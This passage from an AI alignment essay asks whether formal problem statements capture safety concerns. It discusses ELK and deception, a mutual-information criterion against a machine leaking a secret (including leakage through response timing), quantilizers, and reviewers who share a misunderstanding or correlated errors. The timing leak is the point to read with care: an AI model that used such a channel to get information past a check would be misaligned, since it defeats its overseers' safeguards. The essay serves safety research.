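ARC's work illustrates this tradeoff. ELK's condition on answers is close to the original worry but too imprecise to prove anything about. The matching sampling principle has led to theorems and working estimators, but a reader without any background would be unlikely to guess that it concerns deception.

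A formal statement can produce excellent mathematics because it leaves out the hard part, so fruitfulness is poor evidence that a solution would relieve the concern. Carnap's willingness to exclude cases also suits zoology better than AI safety. Biologists did no harm by no longer counting whales as fish, but if a researcher excludes an awkward case from the definition of "deception", the AI can still deceive people in that way. Carnap's criteria help record what a restatement loses and gains, but someone still has to argue that the exchange is worthwhile.

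### Holding up under optimisation

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, set a stricter standard in 2022. He wants a concept's "true name", his term for a mathematical formulation robust enough that it still matches what people meant even when they optimise hard against it.

One of his examples is mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells you about another. Suppose we want to stop a machine from leaking a secret number X, which is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Requiring its output Y to be uncorrelated with X is a natural first attempt, but it isn't enough, because the machine can output X², which is uncorrelated with X and still reveals whether X is zero. Seeing X² raises an eavesdropper's chance of guessing X from one-third to two-thirds. If we instead require zero mutual information between X and Y, no output that qualifies will help any eavesdropper guess X.

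Part of this criterion is another search, in which an automated prover or optimiser looks for solutions that satisfy the statement as written. The stronger the prover or optimiser, the more evidence its failure gives that no such solution exists. The provers that run on *Formal Conjectures* already search this way. But a person still has to decide whether a solution is degenerate, because an optimiser can't judge relief.

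The mutual information example is supported by a theorem that covers every eavesdropper at once, which is better than a search. Christiano described a similar change of approach in the comments on *My research methodology*. He said that after trying for a while to tell a failure story, a researcher can start asking why such stories seem impossible and try to write an argument that there can't be one. Such an argument can still leave something out. If Y doesn't include how long the machine takes to answer, the secret can leak through that delay even though the theorem holds.

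The criterion also seems too strict as a requirement. A quantilizer is an agent that ranks ordinary actions by how good they look and picks at random from a top fraction, such as the top 1%. If an ordinary action causes a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer's action does so at most one time in 10,000, because selecting from the top 1% can make any outcome at most 100 times more likely. This guarantee weakens by a known amount as the agent selects from a smaller top fraction. A problem statement with a known limit like this may still be usable within that limit.

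### Misunderstandings that everyone shares

Breakers usually learn about a concern from the builders who wrote the statement. If the builders have misunderstood the concern, the breakers may well share the misunderstanding, and then no reviewer can see the resulting flaw.

A failed search for counterexamples can support a formal problem statement without showing that it addresses the right problem. For example, flatmates might agree that their kitchen is filthy because of the dishes and make a rule that every plate must be clean by ten. They spend an evening looking for ways to follow the rule that would still leave the kitchen dirty, and find none. The rule is a good one for the dishes, but it won't remove the smell, which is coming from the drain. They missed this because they searched under the assumption that the dishes were the problem.

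The builders and breakers have in mind a set R′, which they take to be R, the set of solutions that would relieve the concern. They can find a solution in S that lies outside R′, but if they find one that lies inside R′ and outside R, they can't recognise it as a counterexample.

AI reviewers may not help much with this, since they learned from the same writing. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all the systems. Most of those translations were probably fine, so the two models would be expected to agree often. But the researchers warn against treating this agreement as independent confirmation, because different language models make correlated errors.

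One reply is that people often judge cases better than they judge definitions, and can notice that something is wrong with a case even when their theory is mistaken. If a breaker describes a world in detail, including what happens to the people in it, readers may object for reasons that aren't in anybody's definition. ELK already relies on human judgement in this way. But this works only if the description includes the details that matter, and the breaker chooses which details to include.

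Recruiting breakers who understand the concern differently also helps. They could write down their worries before reading the statement, so that the builders' wording doesn't influence them, and then compare the two. People who think the concern is overblown would be useful too, because they don't share the assumptions that make it seem urgent. By the earlier arithmetic, a hundred more reviewers of the old kind would leave the chance of a flaw at 23%, but a failed search by one newcomer who could see just half of the flaws that earlier reviewers couldn't would lower it to about 13%.

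The best reply is that an experiment's results don't depend on what anyone believes about the concern. Christiano gave the chance of finding "unknown unknowns" as a reason to do experiments alongside the theory. An experiment with a weak model can reveal a problem that neither the builders nor the breakers had thought of, provided the researchers measure more than the problem statement specifies. If they measure only what it specifies, they may record a complete success and miss the problem.

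The objection applies to every method, since people who discuss a concern informally can share a misunderstanding too. A written statement at least gives an outsider something definite to disagree with, but neither point lowers the 23%.
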